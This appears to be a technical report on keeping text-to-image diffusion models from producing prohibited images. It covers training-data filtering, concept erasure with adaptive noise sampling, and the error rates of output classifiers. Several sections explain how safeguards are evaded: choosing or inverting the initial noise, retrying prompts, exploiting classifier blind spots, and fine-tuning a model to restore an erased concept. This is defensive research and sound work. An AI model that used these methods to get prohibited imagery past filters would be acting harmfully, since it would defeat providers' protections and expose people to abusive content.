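Running more tests on the same array increases false alarms. If a provider applies ten independent tests and each rejects 1% of genuine arrays, nearly 10% of honest submissions will fail at least one. The provider can make each test reject fewer genuine arrays, but then more altered arrays will pass.

A larger problem is that dangerous noise can be statistically normal. Moving a noise array to a nearby one that causes a failure barely changes its length. Even genuine random noise, which would normally pass a test of randomness, sometimes produces a prohibited image. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues found in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) that in models with a concept erased, noise that leads back to that concept can be about as probable as noise for ordinary images. Statistical screening is therefore worth having as a quick check for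 malformed input, but it can't make it safe for users to control the noise.

### When the weights are public

These controls don't restrict anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If a company both publishes a model and hosts it, users can look for failures on their own copy, where the company can't see them, and then try on the hosted service only a prompt and seed that worked. A cap on attempts therefore gives little protection. It helps more if the server draws the seed itself or derives it from a secret key, because users then can't make the service use the seed they found.

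## Training the generator to avoid prohibited content

Users who download a model can discard its prompt filter and ignore any cap on attempts, but they still get the weights as the developer trained them. The developer can make prohibited images rarer by filtering the training data before training or by applying concept erasure afterwards, though neither method eliminates them. Adaptive noise sampling, a 2026 addition to concept erasure, concentrates the retraining on noise that still causes failures.

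### Filtering the training data

Researchers can learn little about the effect of unsafe training images by comparing commercial generators, because companies keep their datasets private and their models differ in many other ways. Friedrich and colleagues avoided this problem by training generators of the same design on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million synthetic pictures, most of them from FLUX models. LlavaGuard, an image-safety classifier, flagged 96,000 of these, or 1.21%. The researchers removed every flagged picture to make one dataset and added copies of flagged pictures to make two others. They then tested each model on their 10,000 mostly adversarial prompts.

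| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.21% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Five training runs on each of the first two datasets gave averages of 17.7% for the filtered data and 21.8% for the unfiltered data. The published 95% ranges, 16.7% to 18.8% and 21.5% to 22.1%, treat all 25 measurements per dataset as independent, although they come from only five trained models. Using the five models' averages instead widens the range for filtered data to about 15% to 20%. The results of these repeated runs also include the duplicated figures that cast doubt on the study's seed comparison. However, separate retraining with two training seeds gave 15.6% both times for filtered data and 20.0% and 19.7% for unfiltered data, so a gap of about four percentage points looks real.

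LlavaGuard both filtered the data and graded the results, which could have exaggerated the benefit. But three other classifiers also flagged fewer images as unsafe from the model trained on filtered data. Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality, with an FID of 28.1 compared with 27.9.

Filtering makes little difference to a user who can retry. On adversarial prompts alone, it lowered the rate of unsafe images from 22.8% to 18.3%. A user who draws a new prompt from that set each time would need four tries instead of three for at least an even chance of an unsafe image.

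Filtering works better for some kinds of content than for others. Removing the flagged pictures cut the rate of images showing nudity from 4.5% to 2.7%, but the rate of hateful images rose slightly, from 0.45% to 0.57%. Nudity has a recognisable appearance that a generator can learn from examples, while hatefulness often depends on context. The number of images removed is also a poor guide to how much filtering helps. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 percentage points of the increase in unsafe output.

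Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the number of unsafe images matters or only their share of the data. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million, the unsafe rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A million-image dataset with 1.21% unsafe content gave a rate of 21.5%, close to the result for the full dataset. For a fixed amount of training, developers should therefore track the share of unsafe images, since a small number can have a large effect in a small dataset.

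### Why filtered models still fail

Unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed don't explain most of the remaining failures. To test this, the researchers admitted only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data and lowered the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 13.6%. Synthetic training images weren't the cause either. A model trained on about 1.5 million real photographs, with every LlavaGuard-flagged image removed, had an unsafe rate of 23.1%.

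Part of the explanation lies in the text encoder. Developers often use a ready-made encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the generator. The encoder has already learned from its own data, so filtering the generator's images doesn't remove any unsafe associations it contains. Friedrich and colleagues compared three encoders:

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered data | Unsafe output, 1.21% unsafe data |
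|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to respond less strongly to unsafe content. With filtered data, it lowered the rate of unsafe images by about a third compared with ordinary CLIP. The reduction was larger compared with T5-Gemma, but some of that difference comes from the encoder design. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data also gave fewer unsafe images than T5-Gemma with filtered data, so the choice of encoder mattered more than filtering in this experiment. SafeCLIP scored lower than T5-Gemma on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, but ordinary CLIP had a similarly low score, so the safety training probably didn't cause the drop.

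The encoder's contribution is hard to remove afterwards. The researchers calculated the average difference between the encodings of unsafe and safe prompts, then removed that component from the encodings. The unsafe rate was then 16.8%, compared with 15.6% before the change and 15.4% after removing a random component of the same size. They concluded that much of the problem lies in the generator, which can combine harmless things from its training data into an unsafe picture. That explanation is plausible but rests mainly on ruling out alternatives.

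Later training can also undo much of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues trained their models further on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the unfiltered one, so the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that the extra training made all content more realistic, including unsafe content. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after every round of training, even if the new data is harmless.

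### Filtering with a harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering training data prevents a generator from producing sexual images of children. To avoid generating such images, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They removed pictures of children from the training data, kept pictures of glasses, and tested whether the generator could still produce a child wearing glasses. This mirrors child-safety organisations' recommendation to keep children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Removing only illegal images isn't enough, because a generator may combine two things that appeared separately in its training data.

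The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. The best method combined a model that examines each image and its caption with a search for child-related words. It found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a labelled sample from one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. They applied it to two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. It removed about 27% of each but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one. A better method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run on the larger dataset.

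The researchers then trained generators from scratch with and without the filter, and asked people to judge the pictures. Raters were less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed the stand-in, and they judged the people in them to be at least six years older. But a user of a filtered model still needed at most 12 tries for a 95% chance of success, which means that more than one try in five succeeded. They tested only the generator, so a hosted service that also uses an output classifier could be considerably safer.

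Creţu and colleagues found that filtering gave almost no protection once they trained the models further on ordinary pictures of children. The filtered models then needed at most one more try than the unfiltered ones. The researchers conclude that filtering offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight models.

A perfect filter would have the same weakness. To simulate one, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have seen it. None of their prompts produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses. A user who can alter the weights can therefore quickly add a missing concept.

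Filtering can also remove content the developer wants to keep. With the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most of the dataset's playground pictures contained children. The effect did not appear with the smaller dataset, in which many pictures contained no people.

Using glasses as a stand-in limits how far these results apply, because glasses are common in ordinary photographs and a generator may combine them with a child more or less easily than it would combine prohibited elements. The experimental models were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because the same detection rate misses more pictures of children and larger models combine concepts better.

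### How concept erasure changes a generator

Concept erasure avoids training a generator from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, ESD, in 2023. It trains the model to move away from the concept's name, like classifier-free guidance in reverse.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with parameters $\theta^*$, and updates another copy, with parameters $\theta$. The copy being trained starts from random noise and partly generates a picture of the concept $c$, which gives a noisy array $x_t$. The frozen model then estimates the noise in this array with the prompt $c$ and without a prompt. ESD combines the two estimates into a target:

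$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\bigr]$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how strongly the target points away from the concept. Training then reduces the squared difference between this target and the new model's estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}} \bigr\rVert^2$$

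For example, the frozen model might estimate one number in the noise as 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 with the concept's name. If $\eta$ is 1, the target is 0.50 − (0.70 − 0.50), or 0.30. The name raises the frozen model's estimate by 0.20, and the new model learns to lower it by the same amount. Over all the numbers and many denoising steps, this pushes the picture away from the concept.

ESD needs no collection of prohibited pictures, because the model generates its own training examples. But the loss uses only the concept's name, so training affects prompts with other wording only to the extent that they rely on the same weights. The loss also does not require the generator to lose the ability to draw the content. ESD may therefore teach the model to avoid a concept when a prompt names it, while leaving other ways to produce it.

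### What erasure leaves behind

A model that avoids a concept can look the same in an ordinary test as one that can no longer draw it. The difference matters when users control the noise, because noise that already favours the prohibited picture might bypass the learned avoidance. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that Lu and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2026). They separate methods that disrupt the model's internal guidance towards a concept from those that make the concept less likely to appear at all.

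Rusanovsky and colleagues tested what remains of a concept after a model is altered to erase it. For each picture of an erased concept, they calculated initial noise from which the altered model would reproduce it, a process called inversion. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh's style, and churches, although they did not test every method on every concept. In every combination they tested, they found noise from which the model closely reproduced the pictures.

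The nine methods included SalUn, which failed on only about 2% of random images in the seed tests, and AdvUnlearn, which its developers trained against prompts designed to bring erased content back. So neither a low failure rate nor adversarial training on prompts rules out noise that brings the content back.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether the noise was plausible, since a very improbable array would rarely arise by chance. They calculated each array's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable noise. They then compared the values for erased pictures with those for ordinary photographs that they had also converted back into noise:

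$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{erased pictures},\ \text{fresh Gaussian noise})}{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{ordinary photographs},\ \text{fresh Gaussian noise})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one group would have to move to match those in another. A high ratio would mean that erasure had pushed the concept into improbable noise, while a ratio of 1 means that noise for erased pictures is no less plausible than noise for ordinary photographs. The highest ratio for any method and concept was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes, and some ratios were below 1.

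These ratios need careful interpretation because the noise for ordinary photographs wasn't typical of fresh Gaussian noise either. In one example, the average negative log-likelihood was 24,400 for pictures of erased nudity, 24,900 for ordinary photographs and about 23,300 for fresh noise. The first figure corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 137 instead of the usual 128, so a simple length check would catch most of the recovered arrays in this example. It could still miss others, such as the noise for one church picture, which had a negative log-likelihood of 23,050, close to the value for fresh noise.

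The researchers had to start with the model's weights and a picture of the erased content, and someone who already has a prohibited picture gains little by reproducing it. The experiment shows that suitable noise exists, but not how easily a user could find noise for a new picture.

It is also unclear how much of the reproduced picture comes from the model and how much from the noise. The researchers cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and ran the same test on the shuffled picture. After they put the squares back in order, the similarity to the word "church" was only about 10% lower than for the original. A generator that can roughly reproduce even a scrambled picture may be copying information from the noise. But the reproduction was much less accurate than for normal pictures, so copying probably doesn't explain everything. This matters less for a provider that accepts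 noise arrays, since the user gets the prohibited picture either way.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also found several very different noise arrays that led to almost the same picture, so changing the model's response to a single array would not stop it from producing that picture. An erasure method has to work across many parts of the noise space at once.

### Training on the noise that still fails

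Standard erasure methods choose their training noise at random. This works well when a concept appears in most pictures, but it becomes inefficient as erasure succeeds. If only 10% of noise arrays still produce the concept, about 66% of random batches of four contain none of those arrays. If the rate falls to 1%, about 96% of batches contain none.

Each update that trains the model to avoid a prohibited concept can also damage its ability to draw other things, which limits how many updates a developer can make. Updates on noise that already produces safe images use up some of that number without directly correcting a failure. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* proposes adaptive noise sampling, so that more of the updates are on noise that still brings the concept back.

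The method starts with a classifier that scores the picture made from noise $z$ and concept $c$. The score, $A(z,c)$, runs from 0 for no sign of the concept to 1 for certainty. Ideally, training would draw noise in proportion to both its ordinary probability and this score:

$$U(z\mid c) = \frac{A(z,c)}{Z(c)}\,\mathcal{N}(z;0,I) \qquad\qquad Z(c)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\bigl[A(z,c)\bigr]$$

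Here $\mathcal{N}(z;0,I)$ is the standard Gaussian distribution, and $Z(c)$ is the average score over all Gaussian noise. Dividing by $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The study calls $U$ a tilted distribution because it shifts probability towards noise with high scores. Compared with ordinary sampling, the probability of an array with a score of 0.8 is multiplied by a factor eight times as large as for an array with a score of 0.1.

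Drawing noise directly from $U$ is impractical because nobody knows the scores in advance and they change whenever the model changes. The method instead draws ordinary Gaussian noise and gives high-scoring arrays more influence on the update. This technique, known as importance sampling, relies on the following identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim U}\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[\frac{A(z,c)}{Z(c)}\,\mathcal{L}\right]$$

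The loss $\mathcal{L}$ can come from ESD or any other erasure method that trains in repeated steps. The sampling method alters this training loop, so the study could not apply it to UCE and MACE, which have no such loop.

In practice, the software estimates $Z$ from a small batch and adds a constant, $\gamma$, to the denominator. The weight for each noise array is

$$w = \frac{A}{\hat Z+\gamma}$$

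where $\hat Z$ is the batch's average score and $\gamma$ is 0.0001. Without $\gamma$, a batch in which every picture scored zero would require dividing zero by zero.

### One batch, worked through

In each update, the current model generates a picture from each of 20 random noise arrays, and the classifier scores the pictures. The software keeps the four with the highest scores. It then adds fresh Gaussian noise to those four, as ordinary diffusion training does, and applies the erasure loss with the calculated weights. Only the initial noise affects which pictures the software keeps.

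Suppose the top four scores are 0.92, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.43, and the other 16 add up to 1.20. The total is 4.00, so the batch average is 0.20. The highest score then has a weight of 0.92 / 0.2001, or about 4.60.

| Noise arrays | Score | Weight | Share of the weight used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.92 | 4.60 | 33% |
| Second | 0.81 | 4.05 | 29% |
| Third | 0.64 | 3.20 | 23% |
| Fourth | 0.43 | 2.15 | 15% |
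| Other 16, on average | 0.075 | 0.37 | Discarded |

The four selected arrays account for 70% of the batch's total weight. Ignoring the other 30% saves computation, but the update then only approximates the importance-sampling formula. The approximation is better when a few arrays have nearly all the high scores.

The weights of all 20 arrays add up to almost 20 whether the scores are high or low, so they mainly determine which arrays influence an update, not how strong the whole update is. But when the scores become very small, $\gamma$ lowers the weights, so updates weaken as the remaining signs of the concept disappear. For example, if the average score falls to 0.00002 and the highest is 0.0001, $\gamma$ reduces the highest weight from 5 to about 0.8.

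The software treats the weights as fixed numbers when it updates the model, so it doesn't have to calculate how a small change to the parameters would affect every denoising step behind each score. That calculation would take far more memory. Peak memory use was 22 to 24 gigabytes, about the same as for standard erasure.

The extra pictures still take time to generate. Scanning 20 candidates took about 44 seconds per update on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. Even though ACE needed only 500 updates instead of 2,000, its total training time rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes. ESD took about three hours longer, and EAP about one hour longer. This extra time is needed only once, during training, and doesn't slow image generation afterwards.

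### Failures before and after

The study added adaptive noise sampling to four erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then repeated its test of 200 nudity prompts with 20 random seeds each. One classifier guided the training and another graded the results. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Failures in 4,000 images, before | After | Reduction | FID, before and after | CLIP score, before and after |
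|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 61% | 18.49, 18.32 | 0.221, 0.223 |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 88% | 18.45, 18.97 | 0.236, 0.243 |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 44% | 16.70, 17.75 | 0.236, 0.234 |
| RECELER | 693 | 326 | 53% | 18.66, 17.27 | 0.237, 0.244 |

The method did not consistently reduce picture quality in these tests. ESD and RECELER improved on both measures, with a lower FID and a higher CLIP score. ACE followed prompts more closely but had a worse FID, and EAP became slightly worse on both. A developer therefore can't assume that making a generator safer will preserve its picture quality.

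The improvement would make retrying noticeably slower. A user who drew a new prompt from this set for every try would need 46 tries with ACE, or 14 with ESD, for an even chance of at least one failure, up from 6. The re-emergence rate also fell, to 0.5% for ACE and 2% for ESD. The study does not report an any-seed failure rate for the retrained models either.

After adaptive sampling, human annotators labelled 1.2% of ACE's images and 2.8% of ESD's as failures, but 18.6% of EAP's and 21.8% of RECELER's. At that rate, a user could still get a failure from RECELER within a few tries. The grading classifier had labelled only about 8% of RECELER's images as failures.

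Most of the benefit may come from weighting candidates by score rather than from searching through 20 of them. In one version of the test, the software generated only four candidates and trained on all of them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. ACE's failures still fell from 491 to 95, and ESD's fell from 510 to 238. A developer with little computing time could therefore start with a smaller batch. Standard and adaptive training used different numbers of updates, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

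The guiding classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers added enough noise to the pictures to lower the classifier's average confidence from 0.77 to 0.25, adaptive sampling still reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 308. With clean pictures, it reduced them to 201. The classifier does need to recognise the prohibited content in some form, because the method gives little weight to failures that the classifier misses.

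The gains were smaller on the two newest models in the study:

| Model | Erasure method | Failures in 4,000 images, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | ESD | 673 | 250 | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | EAP | 1,413 | 985 | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DUO | 1,245 | 938 | 25% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | EraseAnything | 1,002 | 703 | 30% |

The classifier still flagged nudity in 23% of images from the retrained Stable Diffusion 3 and 18% from the retrained FLUX.1. CLIP scores improved slightly for both models. The newer models used different erasure methods, so it is unclear whether the models' design or the erasure method limited the gain. The study doesn't report run-to-run variation for FLUX.1.

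Adaptive sampling was less useful for erasing ordinary objects. It made three of the four methods slightly worse at removing the chosen object, although all four became better at drawing other objects. With adaptive sampling, for example, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.1% of EAP's pictures, up from none. The standard methods had already almost eliminated these objects, leaving little room for improvement.

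### Why the result is not a guarantee

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* claims that failures consistently become less common, but not that a concept is certain to be removed. Much of this limit comes from ACE's retraining process, which examined about 10,000 noise arrays (20 candidates in each of 500 updates). If 1 in 10,000 arrays brought the concept back, training would encounter one such array on average and would have about a 37% chance of encountering none. Training on other failures may also correct the rare ones, but the sampling method can't ensure it.

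Rare failures matter much more if users can adjust the initial noise. Suppose retraining lowers one prompt's failure rate from 12.3% to 1.5%, matching the change in ACE's average. By the geometric bound, at least half of all noise arrays would still be within 2.17 units of a failure, up from 1.16 before retraining.

The study also repeated its two prompt attacks on the retrained models. The attack with access to the weights succeeded 23.3% of the time against ESD, down from 76.4%. The attack without that access succeeded 35.6% of the time against ESD, down from 45.7%, and 32.4% against EAP, down from 53.1%. ACE did much better, with attack success rates of 2.4% and 0%.

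Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a test that adjusts the noise to make a retrained model fail. The results therefore support using adaptive sampling where users can only retry or choose an integer seed, but they don't show how well it works against someone who can supply their own noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues' inversion test doesn't show this either, because it covered standard erasure methods and not versions retrained with adaptive sampling.

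A developer could try to close the gap by searching for failing noise during training instead of only picking from random candidates. This would resemble AdvUnlearn's adversarial training, but with noise in place of prompts. It could be slow. If each update ran four searches of 100 images each, and each image took as long as it did in the candidate scan, 500 updates would need about five days on one graphics processor. The developer would then have to test the trained model with a different search method, since a model trained against one search may still fail against another.

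## Checking the finished image

Even a retrained generator sometimes produces prohibited content, so a hosted service still needs an output classifier. But the classifier makes mistakes too, and a user who controls the noise may be able to find them.

### From a score to a decision

An output classifier turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers that describe its features. From these it calculates a score, which is higher the more the image resembles prohibited content. The provider chooses a threshold, and the service blocks any image that scores above it. For an image $x$ with score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the two kinds of error are

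$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr\bigl(s(x)\le\tau \mid x \text{ prohibited}\bigr) \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Pr\bigl(s(x)>\tau \mid x \text{ harmless}\bigr)$$

Lowering the classifier's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose a service makes a million images a day, 1,000 of them prohibited, and its classifier misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Then 50 prohibited images get through, and the service blocks 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked images are harmless, which is why providers hesitate to lower the threshold much further.

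### Stable Diffusion's original filter

Stable Diffusion's first public release, in August 2022, came with an output classifier but almost no explanation of how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, pieced it together from the code. The filter uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. It compares the image's embedding, $e$, with 17 stored embeddings, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each of which represents a prohibited concept. It blacks out the image if, for any concept $j$,

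$$\cos(e, c_j) > t_j$$

where $t_j$ is that concept's threshold. If the image resembles any of three further concepts, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds.

The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them, and later told Rando and colleagues that they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The researchers still recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two, because the list of likely words is short. All 17 were sexual, so the filter ignored violence and gore. The three concepts that made it stricter described children.

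The filter was unreliable even for nudity, because an embedding summarises the whole picture and a prohibited detail in a busy scene may hardly affect the embedding. The researchers suggested checking parts of the image separately. They also found false alarms that depended on the seed. When they asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none of the pictures was explicit. With Joe Biden or an unnamed man in the same prompt, it blocked none. An honest user could therefore get past a false alarm by retrying, and the same method could get a prohibited image past the filter.

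### Error rates on generated images

Many safety classifiers were trained on photographs, and some of them do worse on generated pictures. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images they had labelled, some from the web and some from a gallery of AI-generated art. For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 score of 0.833 on web images and 0.727 on generated ones. F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Painterly images and grids of several small pictures caused many of the errors, so a service that returns four pictures in a grid should check each one before joining them.

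The two best classifiers for hateful images were Q16, an older classifier, and GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of harmless ones.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a tool called Moderation API on 89.2%. These figures count misses and false alarms together, so a classifier could score 89.2% and still miss a large share of the unsafe images if most of the images were harmless.

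Newer classifiers can still miss most harmful images of a kind their developers didn't plan for. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. They tested classifiers on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types.

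| Classifier | Harmful images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94.4% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 85.4% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 79.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 57.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 56.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 37.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions | 9.2% | 0% |

We can infer little from these figures about how often the same classifiers miss nudity, which is much easier to recognise. But they show that a provider has to test a classifier on every kind of content the provider prohibits. Giving Llama Guard 4 the prompt as well as the image raised its detection rate from 14.6% to 43.0%, and this takes little extra effort for a provider that already has the prompt.

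The method in the last row breaks the decision into parts. For each of five ways an image can help someone do harm, GPT-5.4 checks whether the relevant content is there, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the presentation supports it. It also checks whether the context makes the image harmless. This takes an average of 1.57 model calls per image. Zhu and colleagues used the same five categories to write the test prompts, so the method may do worse on harms outside them. With only 200 harmless images, a measured false alarm rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

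### Why images that pass are not a random sample

A classifier's miss rate on a test set is an average over the images in that set. The images it misses are mostly of the kinds it handles badly, so if a user makes more images like them, the classifier misses a much larger share.

Suppose that 90% of prohibited images are of ordinary kinds, of which the classifier misses 1%, and 10% are of unusual kinds, of which it misses 41%:

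| | Ordinary kinds | Unusual kinds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prohibited images | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Classifier misses | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Share of missed images | 18% | 82% | 100% |

The test set gives a miss rate of 5%, but 82% of the prohibited images that pass are of unusual kinds. If a user takes one of these and makes another prohibited image of the same kind, the chance that the classifier misses it is

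$$0.18 \times 1\% + 0.82 \times 41\% \approx 34\%$$

After a second success, the chance of another rises to about 41%, because the user has learned where the unchanged classifier is weak. A user who can only retry learns which prompts exploit that weakness, while one who controls the noise can also try arrays close to one that worked.

A classifier's test results can fail to carry over to new images even when nobody is searching for images it misses. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same four classifiers on their training images and on the images that their models generated, mostly from adversarial prompts. On the 7.94 million training images, LlamaGuard-3 was by far the strictest, flagging 12.8%, while ShieldGemma flagged 1.7%. On images from the model trained on filtered data, LlamaGuard-3 flagged 9.2% and ShieldGemma 19.3%. A provider that chose LlamaGuard-3 over ShieldGemma because it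 was stricter on the training images would have had the more lenient of the two on the generated images.

*Breaking Free* (Kotyan, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports that choosing the right starting noise can produce inappropriate images that safety classifiers pass. It gives only examples for safety classifiers and measures success rates on ordinary object classifiers, including some hardened against small pixel changes, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

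### Small pixel changes and different pictures

Developers often harden a classifier by training it on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. If this works, the classifier gives the same answer for any picture very close to one it already judges correctly. Qu and colleagues tested this kind of robustness by changing each colour value by at most 0.01, usually too little for a person to notice. NudeNet, a nudity detector trained from scratch, was among the easiest to mislead, and most of the classifiers were easier to mislead on generated images than on real ones.

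Changing the initial noise can alter the pose, the lighting or the whole composition. On a scale from 0 to 1, many colour values may then change by 0.3 or more, thirty times the limit in that test. The new picture is far outside the region that the hardening covered, even though it looks just as natural. Even a small change to the noise can sometimes have this effect.

With many hosted models, the provider's own server generates the image and checks it at once, so hardening the check against pixel changes defends against something the user cannot do. Hardening is more relevant if the service accepts uploaded pictures for editing. To measure robustness to noise, testers need pictures generated from different starting noise and people to confirm which ones are prohibited.

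### Whether several classifiers make the same mistakes

A second classifier helps most if it catches what the first one misses. In the example with ordinary and unusual images, suppose the second also misses 5% overall. If it misses 5% of each kind, only 0.25% of prohibited images pass both checks. If it misses unusual images as often as the first does, 1.69% pass both, nearly seven times as many.

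Friedrich and colleagues provide a partial test of whether real classifiers are independent. They ran three classifiers on the 7,845,376 training images that LlavaGuard had passed. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 2.1%, ShieldGemma 1.2% and LlamaGuard-3 12.5%. The table compares the overlap between their flags with the overlap expected if the flags were independent.

| Other classifiers that flagged the image | Expected if independent | Actual |
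|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| One | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| Two | 0.43% | 0.93% |
| Three | 0.003% | 0.09% |

All three classifiers flagged the same 7,122 images, about 29 times as many as would be expected if their flags were independent. The flags are clearly related, but this doesn't prove that the errors are, because some of the images may really be unsafe. Nobody labelled these images by hand, so the data can't show which of the shared flags are mistakes.

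The classifiers also often disagree. Based on the published percentages, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged roughly 29% of the 96,000 images that LlavaGuard flagged, LlamaGuard-3 34%, and ShieldGemma 44%. Some of this disagreement comes from different policies, since Stable Diffusion's filter doesn't check for violence. The four classifiers agreed more closely on 1.5 million real photographs. At least one classifier flagged 6.1% of the photographs, compared with 15.7% of the synthetic images. The two collections had different contents, so the gap may not be due only to whether the images were synthetic.

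Human labels in *UnsafeBench* give better evidence that classifiers share mistakes. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V passed, some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols. If the two classifiers erred independently, about 4.4% of hateful images would pass both, so 58 such cases would require around 1,300 hateful images. That would be nearly a third of the dataset's unsafe images, which cover eleven categories. The two classifiers therefore probably share some blind spots, although they work very differently.

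Classifiers with different product names may still have similar training. Four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* use CLIP to extract image features, so they may overlook the same details. A provider should look for a second classifier with a different feature extractor and different training data. The provider can then collect images that passed the first classifier, have people confirm that they are prohibited, and count how many the second one catches. This count is a better measure of what the second classifier adds than its general accuracy.

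If a provider blocks every image that any classifier flags, it may block too many. With all four classifiers, this rule would have rejected 15.7% of the synthetic training images, compared with 1.2% for LlavaGuard alone. The provider could instead send images with a single flag to a slower, more accurate check.

### Training on near-misses

A provider can also retrain its classifier on generated images, especially prohibited ones that only just passed. Results from *UnsafeBench* suggest that this helps. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, had an F1 score for sexual content of 0.692 on web images and 0.815 on generated ones. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, which were trained only on real images, both did worse on generated images. But LLaVA, a general-purpose model with no special training for this task, had a larger gain than MultiHeaded, from 0.674 on web images to 0.866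 on generated ones. Some of MultiHeaded's gain may therefore come from the test images rather than its training.

Qu and colleagues then retrained LLaVA on their own collection, which included many generated images. The retrained classifier, PerspectiveVision, had the best overall performance on five other datasets and was more robust to small pixel changes. But they used ordinary test images and did not test whether someone could evade the retrained classifier by choosing the noise.

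The training set also needs harmless near-misses, such as swimwear photographs that the old classifier blocked. Otherwise, the new classifier may catch more prohibited images simply by flagging more images of every kind. Retraining changes which images pass, so testers have to run a new search against the new classifier, because testing it on the old near-misses shows only whether it has learned the examples it was given.

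### Withholding scores and hiding a second check

The arguments for the remaining defences are based on how a search works, not on measured reductions in successful attacks, so a provider should test them on its own service before relying on them.

Withholding scores and detailed reasons reduces what a user learns from each attempt. If 5% of attempts pass, a plain yes or no carries about 0.29 bits of information on average. A score rounded to two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits. The provider loses little, since it can still record the score internally. Honest users aren't told why the service refused their picture, so they need some way to appeal. A user's own classifier can replace the hidden score only to the extent that it agrees with the provider's.

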